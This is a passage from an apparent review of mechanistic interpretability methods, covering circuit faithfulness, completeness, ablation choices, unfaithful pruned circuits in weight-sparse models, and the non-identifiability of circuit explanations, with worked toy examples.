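The best-known case is Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Ana and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Ana". They propose that the model uses a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Their proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They left all the MLPs running, so their sufficiency result applies to those heads combined with every MLP in the model.

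At the end of the circuit, three "Name Mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once to check whether other heads did the same job, and the margin in favour of the correct name fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, and the researchers added the eight with the largest effect to the circuit as "Backup Name Movers". Before the ablation, some of these heads behaved much like Name Movers, while others attended equally to both names or copied the wrong one. Wang and colleagues suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

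The discovery led them to three criteria for a circuit. Let F(C) be the average margin for the correct name when everything outside circuit C is ablated, and let F(M) be the same margin for the full model.

- **Faithfulness**, which is sufficiency in the terms used here: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness**: for every set K of nodes in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small. The circuit and the model must stay alike however much of the circuit a researcher removes from both.
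- **Minimality**: for every node v in the circuit, there is some set K such that also removing v from "C without K" changes the margin substantially.

The full model's margin was 3.56, and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, or 13%, which gives the 87% mentioned earlier. On minimality, every head changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to establish because there are too many sets K to test them all. When the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model stayed close. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which they chose K one node at a time to make the difference between the two as large as possible. For some sets, that difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

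Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit that left out the backups and some heads that work against the correct answer. Its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's. The smaller circuit looks better if judged only by size and sufficiency. Its incompleteness became obvious only when they removed more heads and the full model kept performing much better than the circuit.

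Gao and colleagues' necessity test corresponds to a single choice of K, the whole circuit. It detects a second path that shares no nodes with the circuit, because that path would keep the model working, but it can miss a path that shares a node with the circuit. Suppose again that P locates the opening quotation mark, and that two nodes, T1 and T2, each supply its type at all times. The model then needs P and at least one of T1 and T2. The circuit of P and T1 passes both tests despite omitting T2, because it is sufficient and removing it breaks the model by removing P. Removing T1 alone reveals the omission, since the circuit then fails while the full model still works.

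Redundancy also occurs in the weight-sparse models. In the circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, Gao and colleagues found that attention layers 2 and 3 write closely correlated values to the same residual channel. They removed layer 3's contribution by hand and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. To check this, they replaced the layer 3 value with a linear function of the layer 2 value throughout the pretraining text. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer 3 value to zero. The simplification appears sound and makes the diagram easier to read, but the diagram now omits a part that the full model uses.

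### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe redundancy in terms of logic gates. A gate consists of several nodes that feed into one receiving node. They built each type of gate in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads, H1 and H2, and zero-ablated the heads separately and together. The receiving node gives these outputs:

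| Gate | Both heads active | Only H1 active | Only H2 active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

A sufficient circuit must include every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. Disabling every gate requires removing all the inputs to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. The smallest sufficient circuit therefore generally differs from the smallest set of parts whose removal disables every gate. Chen and colleagues derive this for gates that connect directly to the output. In the example with P, T1 and T2, an OR gate instead feeds into an AND gate, so removing P is enough to break the model even though the OR gate still works.

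Most automated searches start from a normal run and test which activations they can corrupt without changing the output. In the toy OR gate, this approach never finds both heads. A method that removes edges one at a time keeps whichever head it tests last. A method that learns a switch for each edge, much as Gao and colleagues do for each node, keeps one head, and the switches' starting values determine which. A gradient-based estimate finds neither, because it measures each head's effect while the other is still active.

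Chen and colleagues address this by adding the opposite test, which starts from a corrupted run and identifies activations that restore the normal output. Restoring either input to an OR gate is enough to change the result, so this test finds both. They classify an edge as part of an OR gate if only the restoring test finds it, as part of an AND gate if only the corrupting test does, and as part of an ADDER gate if both do.

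They then applied the method to GPT-2 Small, using activations from altered inputs instead of means. On the task with the two names, removing one edge of an OR gate hardly changed the model's output probabilities. Removing two edges of an AND gate had about the same effect as removing one, while for an ADDER gate, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. These results fit the gates' definitions, but they are not fully independent evidence, because the researchers had used similar interventions to classify the edges. The OR gates also mostly joined heads that Wang and colleagues had given the same role, as one would expect if the heads were backups for each other.

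Removing a circuit found with both tests damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found with the corrupting test alone. This held across three tasks and for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Circuits found with both tests also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues found 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between each pair. For 1,000-edge circuits on the two-name task, pairs found with the corrupting test alone differed on more edges than pairs found with both tests: about 90 more with learned switches, 22 more with one-at-a-time removal and 5 more with the gradient estimate.

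Chen and colleagues attribute the extra variation to arbitrary choices among the inputs of OR gates. That is probably part of the explanation, but their combined version of the learned-switch method averages the results of two searches, which would reduce random variation anyway. They acknowledge that the more complete circuits score no better on sufficiency, so a researcher who looks only at that score has no reason to prefer them. Their measurements also do not show how common OR gates are in weight-sparse models, because they studied a dense model with whole heads and MLPs as nodes.

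### How the score depends on the ablation

By 2024 it was clear that sufficiency scores could change greatly depending on how the ablation was done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated nodes or edges, what values they substituted, and whether they ablated every token position, among other choices.

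The researchers then rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit. Depending on the procedure, the original 87% could rise above 100% or fall below zero, where the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, while resampling generally lowered it. Ablating every token position also lowered it; Wang and colleagues had exempted the positions where each head does its work. Even taking the mean over more reference sentences raised the score. The procedure closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, which ablated edges and distinguished between token positions, gave a median well above 100%.

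The average also hid large differences between sentences. The middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An average margin can look right because very high values offset very low ones. Gao and colleagues use cross-entropy, which makes this less likely because an extremely confident correct answer lowers the loss only slightly, while a confident wrong answer raises it a lot.

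Resample ablation can push accuracy below chance, depending on which prompts the replacement activations come from. In a task about which of three sports an athlete plays, mean-ablating the whole model reduced its accuracy to about 33%, the level of random guessing. When the researchers instead replaced every activation with one from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because the replacements always carried a wrong answer. Activations from a randomly chosen prompt would sometimes carry the right one.

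The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. The same study examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it. Three automated methods that use resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but only because the reference answer assumed zero ablation. All three scored perfectly when compared with the correct circuit for resampling.

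Both answers are correct, but for different tasks. One task includes working out token positions, and the other takes them as given. A circuit's size therefore needs to be reported with the ablation method, the reference dataset and the target loss.

If a circuit passes Gao and colleagues' two tests, its nodes reach the target loss on the examples used when every other node is frozen at its average, and the full model does badly without them. Neither test requires anyone to say what a node computes. Wang and colleagues needed other experiments for that. They checked where certain heads attend and what they write, and called them Name Movers. These heads copied names in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues' proposed algorithm discards the repeated name, so they predicted that repeating both names would confuse the model. When they did this, the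 model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

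## Small circuits that misdescribe the full model

A circuit can pass the sufficiency test and still work differently from the model it came from. The most direct evidence of this in weight-sparse models is Jacob Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, published on the forum LessWrong on 9 February 2026. Drori did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentored by Nick Turner and Jeff Wu. He trained new weight-sparse models, pruned them with nearly the same method as Gao and colleagues, and also found small circuits that were easy to read. But some of the nodes in these circuits did something different in the intact models.

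### Repeating the experiment on simple stories

Drori trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of the SimpleStories dataset. One is dense and has 128 residual channels. The other three are sparse and have 1,024, 3,072 and 4,096 channels, with 1 in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero, respectively. He pruned the models on three tasks and measured circuit size in nodes.

| Task | Examples | Alternatives that count in the loss |
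|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when leo ran to the beach, he"; "when mia was at the park, she" | Every token in the vocabulary |
| Two names | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her"; "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | Only "him" and "her" |
| Questions | "why do you want that key?"; "that is why I want the key." | Only the question mark and the full stop |

The two-name task is a simplified version of the one Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2. The differences in the last column affect how much a circuit has to do. In the pronoun task, the circuit must make a pronoun more likely than every other word, while in the other two tasks it only has to choose between two tokens.

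The main result mostly held up. On both tasks with names, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one to reach the same loss. On the questions task, only two of the three sparse models needed fewer nodes, and the reduction was smaller. That task may have favoured the dense model, because Drori used only sentences that the dense model already completed well. The comparison is also rougher than the original because he did not equalise the number of nonzero weights, which ranged from 0.5 million to 1.4 million.

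The circuits looked interpretable too. In one circuit for the two-name task, an attention head attends most strongly to the beginning of the sentence. It reads from two value nodes: one is negative on male names, and the other contributes a positive amount for female names. The head's output is therefore positive for a female first name and negative for a male one, and a positive output lowers the score for "him". The circuit finds the name near the start, determines its gender and predicts the matching pronoun.

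The question circuit works similarly. A value node is positive on "why", "are", "do" and "can" and negative on pronouns, and the head again favours earlier tokens, so the output is positive for "do you" and negative for "you do". Drori suspects that this explanation is missing something, because attention falls only roughly with position.

Both explanations rest on activations from the pruned model. He examined in four ways whether they also describe the original model.

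### A circuit for a task the model never learned

For the first test, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, the model had to complete "when leo went to the woods," with "is". Stories don't continue like this, so training gave the model no reason to learn the rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% on the intended word.

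The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. This is somewhat reassuring, as Drori says, because the real task had the smaller circuit. But someone who saw only the 30-node circuit could not tell from its size that the task was nonsense.

Part of that circuit may reflect how the full model works. The model does distinguish male from female names, and the search could have reused this distinction and connected it to two unrelated words. The search also had many circuits to choose from, since even 1,000 nodes contain more than 10^57 different sets of 30. Choosing among so many by their task loss is a form of training that adjusts which nodes are kept instead of adjusting the weights.

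Researchers had already seen how powerful this kind of selection can be. Drori cites two earlier studies in which similar masks, meaning patterns of nodes or weights to keep, performed well on vision tasks in networks with random weights. A tiny invented network shows how this is possible. The input x is 1 or −1, and six untrained nodes multiply it by these random weights:

0.7, −1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.9, −0.5

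The network outputs the sum of the six results, which is always 0 because the weights add up to zero. Keeping only the three nodes with positive weights gives 2x, which has the same sign as the input, and keeping only the other three gives −2x, which has the opposite sign. The network therefore appears to contain one circuit for copying the sign and another for reversing it, although it never learned either task.

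A reader objected in the comments that this might just be the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that can match the full network's accuracy when trained separately. The reader compared the search to sorting through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw, which would not prove that we can learn nothing about a screw's purpose from its shape. Drori replied that the lottery ticket hypothesis concerns trained subnetworks, whereas the ones in the studies he cited were never trained, and the reader accepted the correction.

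The reader's comparison is still partly valid for trained networks, where a circuit's structure may be good evidence of what the model learned. But a high sufficiency score alone is not such evidence, because a circuit in an untrained network can also score well. The missing measurement is how many nodes the search would need in an untrained transformer, since the earlier studies used vision networks and the nonsense task used a trained model.

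### Nodes that do something else in the intact model

The second test concerns attention in a circuit for the pronoun task that uses a single attention head. In the original model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the product that determines attention is the same for every position, and the head attends to all positions equally.

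The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Suppose a value node is 7 on "rita" and 0 on the other six tokens of "when rita went to the woods,". Equal attention gives an average of 1, while putting 90% of the attention on the name would give 6.3. Both results are positive, so both can lead to "she".

Drori says that the original model could not have used this shortcut, presumably because the head's other value channels respond to other words and equal attention would mix them. The circuit therefore omits the step where the model finds the name. This could matter for a sentence with one name of each gender. If a male name contributed −7 to the same average, equal attention would give 0, while a head that located the right name could still give a clear answer.

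In the third test, Drori compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning, and he gives three examples of nodes that changed:

- In a circuit for the two-name task, a layer 0 node is negative on female names. In the original model, it is positive on male names.
- A layer 1 attention output in another two-name circuit indicates the gender of the first name and lowers the score for "him" accordingly. In the original model, its activation on the final token does not depend on the first name at all.
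- An MLP output in a question circuit is negative on questions and close to zero otherwise. In the original model, its activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question.

The first example is the mildest, since the node separates male from female names in both models and only the baseline has moved. The other two are more serious because their nodes carry the answer in the circuit but, in the intact model, do not contain the information the explanation attributes to them.

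Pruning can change a node in this way because it removes some of the node's inputs. Suppose a node adds two inputs. The first is 1 for a female name and −1 for a male name, and the second is always the negative of the first, so the node always outputs 0 in the full model. If the search deletes the second input, the node's output matches the gender of the name perfectly. A researcher could then correctly label the node "gender of the name" in the pruned circuit, but the label would be wrong for the full model, where the node's output carries no information about gender.

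### Two rules that fit the same sentences

The fourth test asks whether a circuit predicts what the model does on new sentences. In the two-name task, Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders. Two different rules give the right answer on all of them. One matches the pronoun to the first name, and the other chooses the opposite gender to the second name. They disagree when both names have the same gender, as in the last two rows here, which adapt his examples:

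| Sentence | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her |
| when rita was at the house, mia hugged | her | him |

Drori measured the average probability of the correct pronoun in the 3,072-channel model, counting only "him" and "her". The full model scored 89% on opposite-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones. If it had relied on the second rule alone, its same-gender score would have been close to zero.

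He then ran the pruning search 100 times, changing only the random starting values of the switches and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits had a same-gender score near zero, which means they followed the second rule. These circuits passed the test used in pruning, but they almost always gave the wrong answer on a kind of sentence that the full model usually completes correctly.

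Drori concludes that the full model must have been using the first rule. This correctly describes its overall behaviour, but the drop from 89% to 81% is consistent with the second name having some influence. Although the failing circuits may therefore contain a minor part of the real computation, they misrepresent what usually determines the answer.

A researcher who prunes once will get a circuit that generalises like the model or one that does the reverse, depending on the random seed, and will not be able to tell which from the task loss. Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning set would eliminate the second rule here, but someone has to think of that rule in advance, and a less familiar task may have alternatives that nobody has thought of.

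Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues had described a similar problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained transformers on balanced brackets and on code completion, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or clustering them. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on data like the training set, but less closely on data that tested generalisation. Sometimes only the original generalised, and sometimes the simplified version generalised better. They did not search for a small circuit, so the problem is not unique to pruning.

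### How normalisation magnifies a weak signal

So few nodes can produce a confident answer partly because of normalisation, the rescaling of the residual stream before each layer and before the final output. A transformer often divides the stream by its root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average of the squared channel values. If pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the stream, the RMS falls, and dividing by a smaller number makes whatever remains larger.

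An invented model has four output channels. The first favours the correct pronoun, and ten nodes each write 1 to it, so its value is 10. Other nodes bring the remaining channels to 50, 50 and −70. The RMS of the four channels is 50, so normalisation changes the first channel to 10 / 50 = 0.2. The model multiplies this by 15 to get a margin of 3 for the correct pronoun.

Suppose a circuit keeps only one of the ten useful nodes, and pruning also shrinks the other channels to a tenth of their size.

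| | Correct channel | Other channels | Divided by | After normalisation | Probability of the correct pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 50, 50, −70 | 50 | 0.2 | 95% |
| Circuit, RMS recalculated | 1 | 5, 5, −7 | 5 | 0.2 | 95% |
| Circuit, RMS frozen | 1 | 5, 5, −7 | 50 | 0.02 | 57% |

The one-node circuit gives exactly the same answer as the full model, but it keeps only a tenth of the evidence for that answer. Someone who judged the model's mechanism by the circuit's size would think it used one node, when it actually uses ten.

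Drori found signs of this effect in his own models. The RMS after the last layer was smaller in the pruned model than in the original, so the final normalisation magnified the remaining activations more. He then repeated the pruning with frozen normalisation. For each batch of text, he ran the original model, saved the numbers its normalisation layers divided by, and used them in the pruned model. The circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger.

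Freezing also made the circuits generalise better to same-gender sentences in the 3,072-channel model but worse in the 1,024-channel model. The worse result surprised Drori, who still thinks freezing is right in principle but acknowledges that it does not fully solve the problem.

The result may be mixed because freezing prevents a few nodes from standing in for many but does not favour one pronoun rule over the other on sentences where both give the same answer. Drori also points out that he tuned the search settings only once for each model and task, then used them for all 100 runs. One model's settings may have happened to favour the wrong rule, which would make the 100 runs less independent than they appear.

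Even with frozen normalisation, the scale that Gao and colleagues fit to a circuit's final scores could magnify a weak margin. In the last row of the table, a fitted scale of 10 would bring the margin from 0.3 back to 3 and the probability back to 95%.

### Deleted nodes whose effects cancel

A commenter on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gave another explanation. The commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts, argued that a search in a large network can delete several nodes that matter to the computation, as long as the effects cancel out. With enough nodes to choose from, the search can produce almost any result while keeping very few of them.

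An invented case with three nodes makes the argument concrete. Node K is 2 if the first name is female and −2 if it is male. Nodes U and V depend on the verb. On the task's sentences, they are either both 5 or both −5, equally often. The margin in favour of "her" is

m = K + U − V

Both U and V average zero, so mean ablation and zero ablation give the same results.

| Deleted nodes | Margin for the correct pronoun | Accuracy | Loss |
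|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% | 0.13 |
| U and V | 2 | 100% | 0.13 |
| U only | −3 or 7 | 50% | 1.52 |
| V only | −3 or 7 | 50% | 1.52 |

A search for the smallest circuit returns K alone, which meets a target loss of 0.15. Deleting either U or V separately makes the model wrong half the time, although the natural interpretation of the circuit is that neither has anything to do with the task. The circuit can omit both because they cancel in the full model on the task's own sentences. They may not cancel on other sentences. If U is 5 and V is −5, for example, they add 10 to the margin, and the model predicts "her" whatever the name, while the circuit still predicts the pronoun that matches the name.

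Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that small circuits can be just as misleading in an ordinary dense model. They split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many small pieces called subcomponents, and looked for the ones needed to predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They then searched for a small set that worked with everything else deleted, and found six subcomponents that raised the probability to 0.895.

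The six subcomponents form a simple explanation. Four carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The set also works if "lady" replaces "princess". But when Bushnaq and colleagues restored the combination of deleted subcomponents that did the most damage, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. They explain that the six are enough to promote "her" but cannot suppress other pathways in the model that favour different words. When the search required a circuit that could withstand such combinations, it kept 150 subcomponents.

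In Bushnaq and colleagues' second example, the model must close an angle bracket, and the test involves no worst-case choice of what to restore. Deleting a group of subcomponents in the second attention layer of the full model reduced the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When they deleted the same group from a circuit of 158 subcomponents, with everything outside the circuit already deleted, the probability stayed at about 1, so a group that is essential in the intact model seems unnecessary in the circuit.

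Neither example isolates cancellation as the cause. The damage in the princess example is also hard to interpret, because deliberately harmful combinations can put a model into states it would never reach by itself. The bracket example is harder to dismiss. In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that their findings cast some doubt on the faithfulness of the circuits most other methods find.

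### How far the criticism reaches

Drori did not directly test Gao and colleagues' published circuits. His models are smaller and were trained on stories instead of code. More importantly, he used zero ablation for these experiments, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. He switched to zero ablation early in the project, after finding that it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss.

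That finding may not be general. A commenter reported that their experiments had mostly shown the opposite. Gao and colleagues also found that setting a nearly constant query channel to zero did more harm than setting it to its average, so one would expect mean ablation to do better in that case. Normalisation may explain part of Drori's result. Zero ablation removes even the average output of each deleted node, so it may shrink the residual stream more than mean ablation does, and normalisation may then magnify the surviving signal more.

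In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. They would have been less impressive, with around 100 nodes for the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name. His choice of zero ablation shows the danger of treating circuit size as a target. It improved the trade-off between size and loss, which looked like progress, but it may have made the explanations worse. His main conclusion is that researchers should not aim only for smaller circuits at a lower loss.

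Drori also limits his criticism to the pruning algorithm and says the results are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. This is fair, because a model can have simple internal mechanisms that a poor search misses. However, the main quantitative evidence that weight-sparse models are easier to interpret is the sixteen-fold difference in circuit size, which Gao and colleagues measured with this kind of pruning. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

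The first of those steps is difficult. In one attempt, Drori deleted nodes from the full model one at a time, ranked them by how much the task loss rose, and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on nearly all text, in ways he could not interpret, and he suspects that they just keep the model's activations in their normal range. A circuit that omits such nodes might still describe the algorithm correctly, so he was not convinced that the low scores proved the circuits were unfaithful.

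Drori would also like someone to test attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each internal feature influences others on a particular input. He expects them to be more faithful than his circuits, because the usual pruning method does not directly minimise the loss on the model's predictions. The graphs can still mislead for other reasons, as the toy network in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows. He suggests looking for cases where a graph leads to a wrong prediction about an unseen prompt, just as the same-gender sentences exposed the wrong pronoun rule.

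## Several circuits and several algorithms for one behaviour

Drori pruned the same model on the same sentences many times, and different random seeds gave circuits that follow different pronoun rules. This is an example of non-identifiability. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one value for it. An explanation of a neural network is non-identifiable if an incompatible explanation passes the same tests.

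Several circuits in one network may reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit may fit several algorithms. Counting the circuit's nodes doesn't help a researcher choose between those algorithms, because the count is the same for each.

### Building XOR twice in one network

An invented network shows both problems. Its task is XOR: the answer is 1 if exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. It has four hidden nodes:

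- h1 = A + B
- h2 = max(0, 2A + 2B − 1)
- h3 = max(0, A − B)
- h4 = max(0, B − A)

The output is 3h1 − 2h2 + h3 + h4, and the network answers 1 if this is above 0.5.

| A | B | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | 3h1 − 2h2 | h3 + h4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

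A researcher can set either pair of hidden nodes, h1 and h2 or h3 and h4, to zero, and the other pair still gives the right answer for every input. Each pair forms a circuit with six edges, so the two can't be ranked by size. But h3 and h4 detect "A without B" and "B without A", while h1 and h2 depend only on how many inputs are 1.

The circuit of h1 and h2 also fits several algorithms. Each node takes three values, so if the researcher wants to describe it as true or false, they have to choose a cut-off.

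| Reading | h1 is true when | h2 is true when | The answer is 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | at least one input is 1 (h1 above 0.5) | both inputs are 1 (h2 above 2) | h1 is true and h2 is false |
| Swapped | both inputs are 1 (h1 above 1.5) | at least one input is 1 (h2 above 0.5) | h2 is true and h1 is false |
| Mismatch | at least one input is 1 (h1 above 0.5) | both inputs are 1 (h2 above 2) | h1 and h2 differ |

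All three readings give the right answer for every input. The standard and mismatch readings would disagree only if h1 were false and h2 true. This never happens, because whenever both inputs are 1, at least one is.

Activation patching can create that missing case. If the researcher copies h1 from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (1, 1), h1 becomes 0 while h2 stays at 3. The circuit's output is then −6, so its answer is 0, but the mismatch reading predicts 1. A similar patch rules out the swapped reading, while the standard reading is consistent with every patch of this kind. This more demanding test therefore leaves one reading of this circuit, but it doesn't always do so for trained networks.

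### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively for explanations. They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

In the "where-then-what" strategy, which Gao and colleagues use, a researcher first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts compute. In the "what-then-where" strategy, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a proposed match, the researcher changes a value in the algorithm to what it would be on another input, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree. The match is perfect if they agree for every possible swap.

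The main example is an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then labelled every neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. For the what-then-where strategy, they tried only two candidate algorithms. Both passed the swap test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

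In another XOR network, they list all 24 labellings of one circuit. In half of them, one first-layer neuron computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither". In the other half, different cut-offs reverse these roles, as in the swapped reading above.

The totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Some of the 24 labellings, such as the standard and mismatch readings, differ only in what one gate would do with inputs it never receives. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so researchers cannot try new ones to distinguish the explanations. A language task has far more inputs, and testing on them would eliminate many explanations.

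But larger networks also have more parts to explain. Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five and counted explanations in the networks that had any. The median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

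They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which had only ten neurons in total, contained 3,209 working circuits. Any of these could complete a circuit that begins in the earlier layers.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that we can choose between explanations by preferring the smallest circuit. They ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more node, and they report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

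### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues do not assume that an explanation must be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps someone predict or control what the network does, even if another explanation does equally well. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

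Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for researchers who do want a unique explanation. One criterion requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Another requires testing the explanation with several kinds of evidence instead of a single score. They are unsure whether these criteria would be enough, because the available evidence may never determine a single algorithm.

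The pragmatic view is reasonable as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions wherever someone plans to use them. The three readings of h1 and h2 predict the same answer for every input, so any of them works for predicting answers. But they predict different effects from editing h1, so the choice of reading matters to anyone who plans to edit it. Drori's two pronoun rules can make different predictions even without an edit.

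### Equally accurate networks with different circuit sizes

Separately trained networks can also behave alike but differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update their hidden units at each step. After each bit, a network had to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, a task called parity. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

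To find out which hidden units store the parity, the researchers ran each network on two different three-bit sequences. They copied the activations of some units from the second run into the first, then fed in three more bits. This succeeded if the network answered as though it had begun with the second sequence. They tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of sequences, and defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

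The circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks had the same architecture, task and accuracy, so none of these explains the difference in circuit size. The study did not examine whether the networks with two-unit circuits were easier to understand.

He and colleagues repeated the test on language models, using Wang and colleagues' two-name task. They chose the 14 attention heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. GPT-2 Small needed three heads to switch the answer more than 90% of the time. Five models of the same architecture, trained by another group with different random seeds, needed two each. At a 95% threshold, some of those five needed three. In one of them, the number of heads needed at this threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training,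 while accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%.

The three-head circuit is much smaller than Wang and colleagues' 26-head one because He and colleagues swapped head outputs only at the last token. They therefore found the heads that produce the answer there but not those that identify the repeated name at earlier tokens, so the smaller circuit leaves out most of the algorithm.

Non-identifiability also has limits in these models. In each of the six models, only one set of the smallest size drawn from the 14 heads passed the 90% threshold. In each of the five seed models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs passed. Fixing the test, the threshold and the size left one circuit, although the test does not determine what its heads compute.

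### What a finite experiment can certify

Researchers usually cannot test a circuit on every possible prompt, so they estimate its success rate from a sample. He et al. show that this can be misleading when there are many candidate circuits, because some will score well by luck. They tested false claims that some set of heads reached a threshold success rate, when even the best set fell half a percentage point short. Estimates from 100 prompts supported the false claim 38% of the time, and those from 2,000 prompts supported it 16% of the time.

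Their alternative is to keep testing until the evidence is strong enough that the chance of accepting a false claim is at most α, such as 5%. The average number of tests is then at least

ln(1/α) / D

where D is the average amount of evidence that each test provides against the most similar network for which the claim is false. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, a researcher needs at least 300 tests on average. For claims that a small set of heads is enough, D shrinks with the square of the distance between the best set's success rate and the threshold, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the cost. If D is zero, no number of tests is enough. This happens, for example, when two networks have identical outputs and the researcher can only observe outputs.

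Showing that a circuit is the smallest possible takes much more work than showing that it is enough. To show that the smallest circuit has three heads, a researcher must find one set of three that is enough and also rule out every single head and every pair.

He and colleagues tested claims of both kinds on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, using 32 to about 45,000 tests for each. Ruling out all single heads in a model took about 1,000 tests, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. They established the exact circuit size in six of 16 combinations of model and task. Recalling a country's capital required exactly two heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but exactly three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

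### When do two circuits count as the same?

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) examined how researchers decide whether two models share a circuit. They trained transformers to write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Given a statement and the available assumptions, each model had to produce the next tactic, a command that advances the proof. Some models were dense, and others had 25% to 90% of their weights set to zero.

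Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit from these models:

- A **core circuit** contains only the attention outputs and MLP neurons needed to preserve the right tactic.
- An **extended support graph** also includes the components that read, route and write the information.
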